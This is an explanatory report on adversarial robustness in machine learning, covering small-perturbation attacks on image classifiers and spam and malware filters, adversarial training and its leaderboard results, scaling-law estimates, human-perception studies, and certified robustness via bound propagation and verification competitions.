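# Robustness to small adversarial perturbations: industrial research and the security of deployed systems

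## What is a small adversarial perturbation, and what counts as robustness to it?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. In the best-known case, someone alters a photograph by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and an image classifier that classified the original correctly assigns the altered copy to another class, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the added pattern a perturbation. Spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness, and companies use them against people who have a strong reason to evade them. Both company laboratories and universities have worked on the problem since the mid-2000s.

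A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. Each colour image in the widely used CIFAR-10 test set is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, so the list has 3,072 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The classifier combines these values with its parameters, which are set during training, to compute a score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score as the label.

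Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how bad the classifier's output is for an input whose correct label the developer knows. The gradient of the loss lists the rate at which the loss changes as each quantity increases. A developer repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the parameters and shifts them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the 3,072 input values, and move those values in the direction that raises the loss.

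### Measuring "small"

Testing robustness only makes sense if there is a limit on how much an attacker can change the input. Otherwise, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed under a stated measure of size. Three measures are most common in the literature, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presents attacks for all three.

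- The l0 measure counts how many of the numbers changed, regardless of how far each one moved.
- The l2 measure is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the square root.
- The l-infinity measure is the largest change to any single number.

Whether one perturbation is smaller than another can depend on which of these measures is used. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l0 size of 3,072, an l2 size of about 1.74 and an l-infinity size of about 0.03. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of size 1 by all three measures. The second perturbation is therefore smaller in l0 and l2 but about thirty times larger in l-infinity.

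The usual budget for images of this size is 8/255 under the l-infinity measure, which lets every value move up or down by eight of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives part of the reasoning behind such budgets. An 8-bit image discards any difference finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not treat two inputs differently when every value differs by less than that. A budget of 8/255 is eight times larger and needs another justification, which is that people still recognise the same object.

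### Why faint changes add up

The simplest classifier, a linear one, multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products and a constant to get a score. It outputs "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Suppose that all 3,072 weights have size 0.02, some positive and some negative, and that an attacker wants to raise the score. The attacker adds 8/255 to every input value with a positive weight and subtracts 8/255 from every value with a negative one. Each change adds only 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.0006, to the score, but together the 3,072 changes add about 1.93.

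Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift then grows with the square root of the number of values, and here it is about 55 × 0.0006, or 0.035. An image with a score of −1 would easily keep its class under the noise but change class under the attack, even though the two perturbations are the same size by all three measures.

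If the weights all have equal size, the ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of inputs, regardless of that size or the budget. With three inputs the ratio is 1.7, but for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it is about 388, so everyday intuition from three dimensions is a bad guide here.

This is the core of the argument that Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google made in 2014. They argued that linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. They trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.6% on the unaltered digits and 99% once they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. That is a far larger change than 8/255, but MNIST pixels are nearly all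 either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

### The one-step gradient attack

A deep network has no single list of weights to read off. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed to treat the network as if it were linear in the neighbourhood of the input, with the gradient of the loss standing in for the weights. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, is one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

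Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the parameters and J the loss. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, moves each input value by ε in the direction of that sign, and clips any value that has left the valid range. Using only the sign is the right choice under an l-infinity limit, because the limit applies to each value separately and changing one pixel by the full ε doesn't reduce how far the others can move. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, the sign gives the largest perturbation that the limit allows. An l2 limit applies to all the values together, so it is better to make larger changes where the slope is steeper.

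On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, a deep maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On a version of CIFAR-10, the error rate was 87.15% with ε at 0.1, but those images had been rescaled, so the result isn't comparable with results for a budget of 8/255. Training maxout networks on digits with added random noise of the same strength barely helped. Their error rates under attack were 86.2% after training with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

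There is evidence against the strict form of the linear explanation, in which the network is exactly linear between an image and its adversarial copy. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the output is an exactly linear function of the input within each region. Under the strict explanation, an image and its adversarial copy should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked this directly and found that they lay in different regions, and that the path towards the adversarial copy was significantly less linear than a path in a random direction. The argument that many small aligned changes add up to a large effect still holds, because it only requires the gradient to be a rough guide over a short distance. But when the function is not linear, one long step is a weak attack, and stronger attacks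 take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Spam researchers had encountered this arithmetic ten years earlier, since the filters of the time were linear classifiers over words. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), a paper from the University of Washington, described filtering as a game. Each change to a message has a cost to the spammer, who makes changes only while their total cost is below the gain from getting through. Spam that no longer sells anything is useless to the sender. The cost limits changes to a message, as the budget limits changes to an image.

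Their model gave both players complete knowledge of each other. Daniel Lowd, also at Washington, and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research thought this unrealistic, and Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much an attacker could find out about a filter by experiment. They put numbers on the question in a companion study. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters on 500,000 messages that users of Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had labelled as spam or legitimate. They then counted how many innocent words a spammer would have to append to get half of the blocked spam through. Guessing from public word lists, with no access to the filter, took 150 words or fewer. With permission to send test messages and watch the result, it took 30. (Random dictionary words backfired. So many spammers were already padding their messages with them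 that they made a message look more like spam.)

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, showed that an attacker could evade non-linear classifiers by following the gradient of the classifier's score. Researchers had hoped for some years that these classifiers would be harder to evade than linear ones. The team, from the universities of Cagliari, Potsdam and Tübingen, mainly attacked software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing a keyword tends to break a PDF, so they let the attacker only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear detector almost every time. The attack also evaded non-linear detectors, though some only after the researchers refined it.

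Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reached the same phenomenon by a different route in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and gave adversarial examples their name. Three of the seven authors were at Google, three at New York University (one of them also at Facebook) and one at the University of Montreal. According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), the group wanted to see what deep networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change that would switch a network's answer. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible. Biggio and Roli insist that the field did not begin with this paper. They have a stake in the matter because they co-wrote the 2013 evasion work, but the dates support them, and the Hotmail experiments show that a company laboratory was working in the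 field years before Google's.

### Who the attacker is

The difference between 150 words and 30 came entirely from what the attacker could find out. A claim that a model resists attack therefore means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The vocabulary is now fairly settled, and the US standards agency NIST publishes an official version, most recently in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

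An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. A malware author only needs a detector to label the malware "harmless", while someone attacking a face-recognition lock needs to be identified as the owner. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, as in the one-step attack above. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters and has two main options. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the real system and learns from its answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, creates adversarial examples with it, and uses them against the real system.

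Adversarial inputs made against a substitute model often transfer to the target. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on 100 files, labelled with the target's answers, and evaded the PDF detectors almost as often as with full knowledge. Goodfellow and colleagues found that models of different kinds tend to make the same mistake. When a deep network and a simple linear model both misclassified an adversarial digit, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore protects it less than it might seem to. Biggio and Roli add that black-box attackers always know something about the target. Anyone who attacks a malware detector, for example, knows what it is for and roughly what it examines.

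This report covers evasion, in which the attacker alters inputs to a finished model. It does not cover tampering with the training data. What the attacker can change depends on the application. An l-infinity budget suits images much better than PDF files, where the natural limit is on the number of keywords added. Biggio and Roli object to looking for the smallest change that works, because a real attacker has no reason to stop just past the boundary between two classes, where a slight adjustment to the threshold would undo the attack. The attacker will use whatever change the budget allows to get a confident wrong answer.

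### What counts as robust

A model is robust on a given input, for a given budget, if no permitted change makes its answer wrong. This is hard to check because there are too many permitted changes to try them all. In a small 8-bit image with 3,072 values, a budget of 8/255 lets each value take up to 17 settings, which allows roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 different perturbations.

Researchers usually report two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. In an invented example with 1,000 test images, a model classifies 940 correctly, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 turns 400 of those into errors. Clean accuracy is then 94% and robust accuracy is 54%. Robust accuracy depends on the budget, so Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy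 against a growing budget. The model with the highest clean accuracy may quickly fall behind others as the budget grows.

The 54% measures empirical robustness, meaning that no attack anyone tried succeeded on those 540 images. Further attacks can only lower the figure. A stronger attack had a similar effect in the PDF experiments. The neural networks first looked much more robust than the other detectors against plain gradient descent, because their score was nearly flat around many malicious files and the gradient was too small to guide the attack. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that drew each file towards known harmless ones, and the same networks became much easier to evade.

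Certified robustness relies on a proof, called a certificate, that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a given input, rather than on the failure of known attacks. If a method could certify the correct answer on 300 of the 1,000 images, the true share of robust images would be between 30%, the share proven robust, and 54%, the share that withstood the best known attack. Both figures hold only for the stated budget, so they don't cover an attacker who tilts the picture slightly, which changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255.

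## How much robustness has adversarial training achieved?

Adversarial training is the main way to make a model withstand small perturbations, and nearly all of the best-scoring robust image classifiers come from it. The developer attacks the training images while the model is still learning, and trains it to give the correct labels anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with their one-step attack. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used many steps instead of one and gave the method the form that most later work has kept. They set it out as one problem inside another:

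min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The symbols have the same meanings as in the one-step attack, and δ is the perturbation. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that maximizes the loss on an image. The developer looks for parameters that minimize the average of this worst-case loss, which is the outer problem. When ε is zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

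### One training iteration

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Developers approximate the answer with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step attack with a smaller step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used fairly typical settings for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. One iteration runs like this:

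1. Take a batch of one or two thousand training images and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to the input values, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget, which means that any value more than 8/255 from its original goes back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
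5. Compute the loss on the attacked images and its gradient with respect to the parameters, and shift the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 out of 255 and the random start moves it to 103. If the gradient is positive each time, the next two steps take it to 105 and 107. A third would take it to 109, so the projection sets it back to 108, the top of the permitted range. It can come down later if the gradient changes sign as the other pixels move. Ten steps of 2/255 cover 20/255, and the permitted range is 16/255 wide, so every pixel can reach either end of its range from any starting point.

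The attack has to start afresh for every batch because the parameters have changed since the last one, and the perturbation that was worst then may now be harmless. Bartoldson and colleagues measured the computation this adds in forward passes, where one forward pass computes the scores for a batch once. An ordinary iteration takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, one to compute the scores and two to compute the gradient for the parameters. Their adversarial iteration takes about 27, of which the ten attack steps account for 20, so it needs about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

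A model trained against a ten-step attack has empirical but not certified robustness, because the attack finds a high loss but not necessarily the highest.

### TRADES and synthetic images

Madry and colleagues trained only on attacked images, which gave the developer no direct control over how much clean accuracy the model lost. Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed a loss called TRADES that has two terms:

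loss on the clean image + β × difference between the outputs for the clean and the attacked image

The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images, and the second penalises any change in output under attack. PGD now searches for the perturbation that moves the output furthest from the output on the clean image, regardless of the correct label. The number β sets the balance between the two terms, and a larger β should generally lower clean accuracy and raise robust accuracy.

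Raising β doesn't always make a network more robust. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Raising β from 2 to 6 cut clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, as expected, but robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β at 3 and then fell to 70.69%. Earlier researchers had found that a β of 5 worked best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that hold most of the top scores on CIFAR-10.

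The other big improvement came from more training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a model can learn to resist attacks on those while remaining much less robust on new ones. Developers now train an image generator, usually a diffusion model, on the dataset and use it to make millions of similar images. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with a 40-step PGD attack. With real images alone, its robust accuracy was 56.85% and its clean accuracy was 77.16%. With nine generated images for every real one, these rose to 73.77% and 94.40%. Training on generated images alone worked almost as well as the best mixture.

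This is an extreme case, because vision transformers need more data than convolutional networks, but it shows that a shortage of images can hurt both kinds of accuracy at once. The trade-off that β controls is therefore only part of why robust models are worse at ordinary classification.

### The CIFAR-10 record

The best source for progress over time is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models mainly with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its maintainers have run the same test on old and new models, so a model from 2017 can be compared directly with one from 2024. An ordinarily trained WideResNet on the list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Madry and colleagues' model has 44.04% robust accuracy at the same perturbation size.

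TRADES raised the figure to 53.08%. Gowal and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then made the largest advance, reaching 65.87% by systematically testing choices in adversarial training, including larger networks and more data. Their models held the top two places in RobustBench's November 2020 rankings, and the best was five points ahead of the nearest competitor. Much of that lead came from extra images from outside CIFAR-10. Without them, the same architecture reached 57.14%. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues replaced the outside images with 100 million synthetic ones and reached 66.10% with the same architecture.

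Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) used a better diffusion model and gained more than four points with half as many synthetic images. Peng and colleagues (2023) redesigned the WideResNet and added 0.4 points. Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, then used 300 million synthetic images and a larger network.

| Year | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Additional training images |
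|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | none |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% | none |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 91.10% | 65.87% | from outside CIFAR-10 |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 88.74% | 66.10% | 100 million synthetic |
| 2023 | Zekai Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic |
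| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points in the first three years and by about eight in the next four. Bartoldson and colleagues' model still led the leaderboard in April 2026. Of the 10,000 test images, it misclassifies 632 without an attack and another 1,997 under AutoAttack. An add-on called MeanSparse initially raised the model's robust accuracy to 75.28%, but a further attack lowered the modified version's accuracy to 73.10%.

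Wu and colleagues reported higher robust accuracy in 2025, reaching 74.97% (95.76% clean) with a large vision transformer. They ran AutoAttack themselves, and the model was not on the leaderboard in April 2026. They compared it with Peng and colleagues' 71.07% rather than with 73.71%, so the advance is a little over one point, not the 3.9 they claim. Most of the improvement seems to come from longer training, since the same network reached 72.17% after 2,000 training passes and 74.97% after 10,000.

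### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Robustness falls quickly as the task gets harder. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 classes. In April 2026, Zekai Wang and colleagues' model led RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list with 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy at the same budget of 8/255. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% robust and 82.45% clean accuracy for their transformer.

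ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on it with half the budget, 4/255. The highest leaderboard score that Bunzel (2026) records in *VanillaBench* is 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy. That model also uses MeanSparse. Further attacks lowered MeanSparse's scores on both CIFAR datasets by more than two points, so the ImageNet figure may be a little too high as well.

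Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a much larger model, a vision transformer with a billion parameters, on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. They report a robust accuracy of 71.0% on 5,000 ImageNet test images, 11.4 points above the previous best. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then finished with a short period on full-size images with three steps. In a trial on a smaller network, halving the width and height of the images in the first stage cut the computation by about 75% and lowered robust accuracy by two points. They trained the large model only against l-infinity attacks, but under an l2 limit it also beat earlier models trained against l-infinity attacks, by 14.2 points. This is some evidence that robustness at this scale extends beyond the exact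 perturbation limit used in training.

### The cost in clean accuracy

When a company deploys a robust model, the model's clean accuracy applies to every ordinary input, and its robust accuracy matters only during an attack. Papers on adversarial training usually report both figures but omit an ordinary model's accuracy. Bunzel, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology in Germany, collected this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The gaps below are averages, in percentage points.

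| Test set and budget | Robust models | Their mean clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to an ordinary model of the same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

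For a buyer who only wants the most accurate classifier, the relevant gap is the one to the best ordinary model. But that gap overstates how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have newer architectures and some have trained on far more data. The gap in the last column is closer to the reduction caused by the method.

Even the figures in the last column are approximate. Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published papers and model collections instead of training the models himself. For 94 of the 184 models that he could match, nobody had published a figure for the exact architecture, so he used the figure for a related architecture. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 17.5 points to 14.0, while the gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 grows slightly, to 7.9. The averages also mix models from 2018 with models from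 2024, and the later ones do better. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 are 5.85 points behind the best ordinary model rather than 12.

How much accuracy the leading robust CIFAR-10 model loses on unaltered images depends almost entirely on which ordinary model it is compared with. Its accuracy of 93.68% is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary WideResNet on RobustBench, but the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50%, so the robust model makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the robust model was trained with 300 million synthetic images. A fair test would train the same network on the same images without attacks.

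Some researchers combine a robust network with an ordinary one to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. MixedNUTS, one such combination on RobustBench, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its robust network uses the same architecture as Zekai Wang and colleagues' model. Compared with that model, MixedNUTS has about two points more clean accuracy and one point less robust accuracy. That is a good tradeoff if attacks are rare, but MixedNUTS runs two networks on each image.

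Bunzel argues that a business might accept losing two points of accuracy in exchange for robustness, whereas a loss of ten could make the model useless in production. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the typical robust model's loss is still at or near ten points.

### Would more computing power solve it?

Since larger networks and more images had helped so much, Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far they could go. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the size of the network and the amount of training data:

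loss = A / N^p + B / D^q + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the experiments determine the other values. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E remains however large both become. Researchers had already fitted formulas like this to language models. Bartoldson and colleagues extended them by letting B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images were. They measured realism with FID, a standard score that compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match.

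To fit the formula, they trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on datasets of 5 million to 100 million images. The images came from seven generator settings, with FID scores from 35.54 down to 1.65. With few exceptions, each network saw each image only once, to separate the effect of more data from the effect of repetition. They fitted the basic formula to 40 runs on the best images and the quality terms to runs on three other sets. The fitted formula then predicted the losses on two held-out sets. Two other fitting methods led to similar conclusions.

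According to the formula, Zekai Wang and colleagues had trained too large a network on too few images. With the same computing budget, a network of 79 million parameters instead of 267 million scored 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher than theirs. The formula also guided the training of the 73.71% model, which used 500 million samples drawn from the 300 million unique images and took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

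Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and no limit on model size or data. They estimate that human performance is about the same, and that a model would need roughly 10^30 operations to match it. That would take 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. They conclude that larger versions of present models won't reach human performance, so researchers need better algorithms and architectures.

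That conclusion looks right, but the number deserves little trust. By their own rule for calculating compute, the runs used to fit the formula took between about 2 × 10^17 and 2.5 × 10^20 operations. The estimate therefore extends a curve fitted over three orders of magnitude by more than nine. A small error in the fitted exponents could change the answer a thousandfold. The plateau is also uncertain because it depends on E, which for perfect images is 0.48 in one version of the formula and 0.52 in another.

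The formula also describes only one family of networks, trained in one way on one dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues say that others should test it on vision transformers and on ImageNet. The two large vision transformers, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, come closest to such a test. On CIFAR-10, the transformer did slightly better than the best WideResNet, which is little evidence against the prediction. On ImageNet, a single large increase in scale brought a gain of more than 11 points. The extra ImageNet data was a billion new images from the web, whereas the synthetic CIFAR-10 images all come from a generator trained on only a small set of real ones. There may therefore be more to gain from scale where new data is available.

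### Do the attacked images still fit their labels?

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the test itself explained the 90% ceiling. A budget of 8/255 is usually justified on the grounds that people still recognise the same object after the attack. The team checked this on the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 assigned each image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

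Assuming people would have classified all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%. GPT-4's is 85.31%. So people misclassified nearly a tenth of the attacked images, very close to the share that was unattainable under the scaling law.

The team also counted the images that no longer fit their label. An image was valid if at least two of the four raters labeled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the raters made the same mistake, because the attack had made the image look like another animal or vehicle. The rest didn't clearly show anything. Without these invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

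An attack within the standard budget can turn a picture of a horse into something that careful observers don't take for a horse, and counting the network's answer as an error is then unfair. Three raters from the research team are enough to show that some such images exist, but the study can't determine whether their share is 10% or 7%. The raters knew what the experiment was about, and a looser or stricter rule for validity would have changed the count. CIFAR-10 pictures are also tiny and hard to make out. The published averages imply that the same people got only 85% to 89% of the unaltered versions right, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. But they might also have misclassified some of the 7,371 images they never saw, which would lower the human figure. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau could easily be luck.

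The attacks also targeted the network rather than the raters, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would do against attacks designed for them. Even with the most generous correction for invalid images, the best model gets about 79% and people get about 96%, so invalid images explain part of the gap, but less than half.

### Do robust models see as people do?

An attack on an ordinary network adds what looks like faint noise, but an attack on a robust one often has to add part of another object, as the horse pictures show, and the resulting image can fool people too. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that this makes robust models useful for producing images that deceive people. Other researchers have found that images designed to control the internal responses of robust networks have some of the intended effect on human observers and on the brains of monkeys. These findings alone do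 not show that adversarial training teaches a network to see as people do.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, put that idea to a harder test. The team, from Ben-Gurion University in Israel and the software company Intuit, took four highly robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for pictures on which two of them disagreed with high confidence. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a garbage truck. The team made 1,008 pictures of more or less recognisable objects by adjusting the inputs to an image generator until the two classifiers gave the desired conflicting labels, rather than by adding small perturbations to photographs. Sixty participants recruited online then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

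Each classifier agreed with people's choices on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, about the 50% expected by chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers agreed with them only about 50% of the time.

The 50% average is limited evidence against the classifiers because the experiment's design guaranteed it. The two targeted classifiers always gave opposite answers, so every human choice matched exactly one of them, and the average over all four had to be about 50%. But the design did not force each classifier's own score to be near 50%. A classifier that categorized images as people do would have matched their choices in nearly all of its comparisons. A simulation by Reznik and colleagues put its expected score at about 86%, and none of the four came close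 to that.

Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers on RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. So these models share something with human vision, but far less than people share with one another. The models' agreement with participants did not correlate significantly with either clean or robust accuracy, though 17 models are too few to rule out a modest link.

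Reznik and colleagues tested only adversarially trained classifiers, so their results leave open the weaker claim that such models are closer to people than ordinary ones are. Golan and colleagues (2020) support that claim. They set robust models against ordinary ones on small images, and people's judgments tended to agree with the robust model's. The stronger claim, that a robust model draws the line between a lion and a truck where people do, does not hold. Adversarial training on ImageNet trains a model to give the same answer for all images within 4/255 of a training image. The generated pictures lay outside those regions, where the training objective does not directly constrain the model's answer.

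## What do robustness certificates prove?

Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack but gives no certificate, or proof, that its answer on an input stays the same for every perturbation within the budget. Even a strong attack can miss an adversarial example. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a case with a handwritten 8 and a budget of 0.1. Projected gradient descent, with 200 steps and ten random starts, failed to change the network's answer, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation within the budget that changed it to "two".

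Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. Most certificates come from bound propagation or randomized smoothing. Bound propagation calculates how much each number inside the network can change. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and takes its most common answer over many noisy copies of the input.

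### Bound propagation

The simplest version uses intervals. Each input value starts with a range of its original value plus or minus ε, and each neuron's range is computed from the ranges of its inputs. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind turned this into a practical way to train networks.

Suppose a neuron computes y = 2a − b, where a lies in [0.4, 0.6] and b in [0.1, 0.3]. The lowest a and highest b give the smallest possible y, 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. The highest a and lowest b give the largest, 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Most networks then apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to the two ends of the range gives the new range. Repeating these steps through the last layer gives a range of possible scores for each class. If the score for "cat" can't fall below 0.5 and no other class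 can score above 0.3, no permitted change to the input alters the answer. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

These ranges always contain every possible value, but they are often much too wide. Suppose that two neurons both pass on a, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent, combines the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other, and gets [−0.2, 0.2]. In a deep network, this excess width grows from layer to layer. The ranges for "cat" and "dog" may then overlap even when the network is robust, in which case the method cannot prove that it is.

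CROWN, a 2018 method from researchers at MIT, UCLA and IBM Research, reduces the slack by bounding each neuron between two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. Both copies of a are then the same expression, so they cancel and the result is exactly zero. ReLU is harder because its graph bends at zero. If a neuron's input z can be anywhere between −1 and 1, CROWN can enclose the graph between two straight lines, such as 0 below and (z + 1)/2 above. At z = 0 the true output is 0 but the upper line is at 0.5, so some slack remains.

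A verifier can remove the rest by splitting the problem into two cases, one where z is negative and one where z is positive. ReLU is a straight line in each case, and the proof has to cover both. This approach, called branch and bound, eventually gives an exact answer, but twenty undecided neurons can produce about a million cases.

### Networks built for easy proofs

Interval bounds on an ordinary network are usually too wide to prove anything, so Gowal and colleagues trained networks on the bounds. Their final loss gave equal weight to the usual loss and to the loss for the worst scores the intervals allowed, with the correct class at its lowest and every other class at its highest. They raised the perturbation budget slowly from zero because training was otherwise unstable. This training made even these crude bounds fairly tight.

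Training with interval bounds raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 21.78% to 32.04%. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, certified accuracy was 6.13% at a perturbation size of only 1/255, compared with 0.1% for guessing. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) added CROWN's bounds during training and achieved lower verified error than intervals alone on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

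Progress on this route has been slow since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists results for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained with a descendant of the interval method. The best one at 8/255 has 35.49% certified accuracy and 57.19% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is about 3.5 points higher than DeepMind's eight years earlier. Kaulen calls his networks state of the art, but networks of a different design may do better.

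Kaulen checked 10,000 test images for each network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image, and about 5% of the 60,000 checks timed out. At a budget of 2/255, his standard network has 66.04% certified accuracy and a wider version has 60.28%. But 6.58% of the checks on the standard network timed out, against 14.33% on the wider one. If every image that timed out were robust, the standard network's robust accuracy would be 72.62% and the wider one's 74.61%. The wider network could therefore be the more robust of the two.

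### The verification competitions

An annual competition compares the verifiers by running every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's bounds with branch and bound, won in 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that NeuralSAT from George Mason University came second of seven ranked tools.

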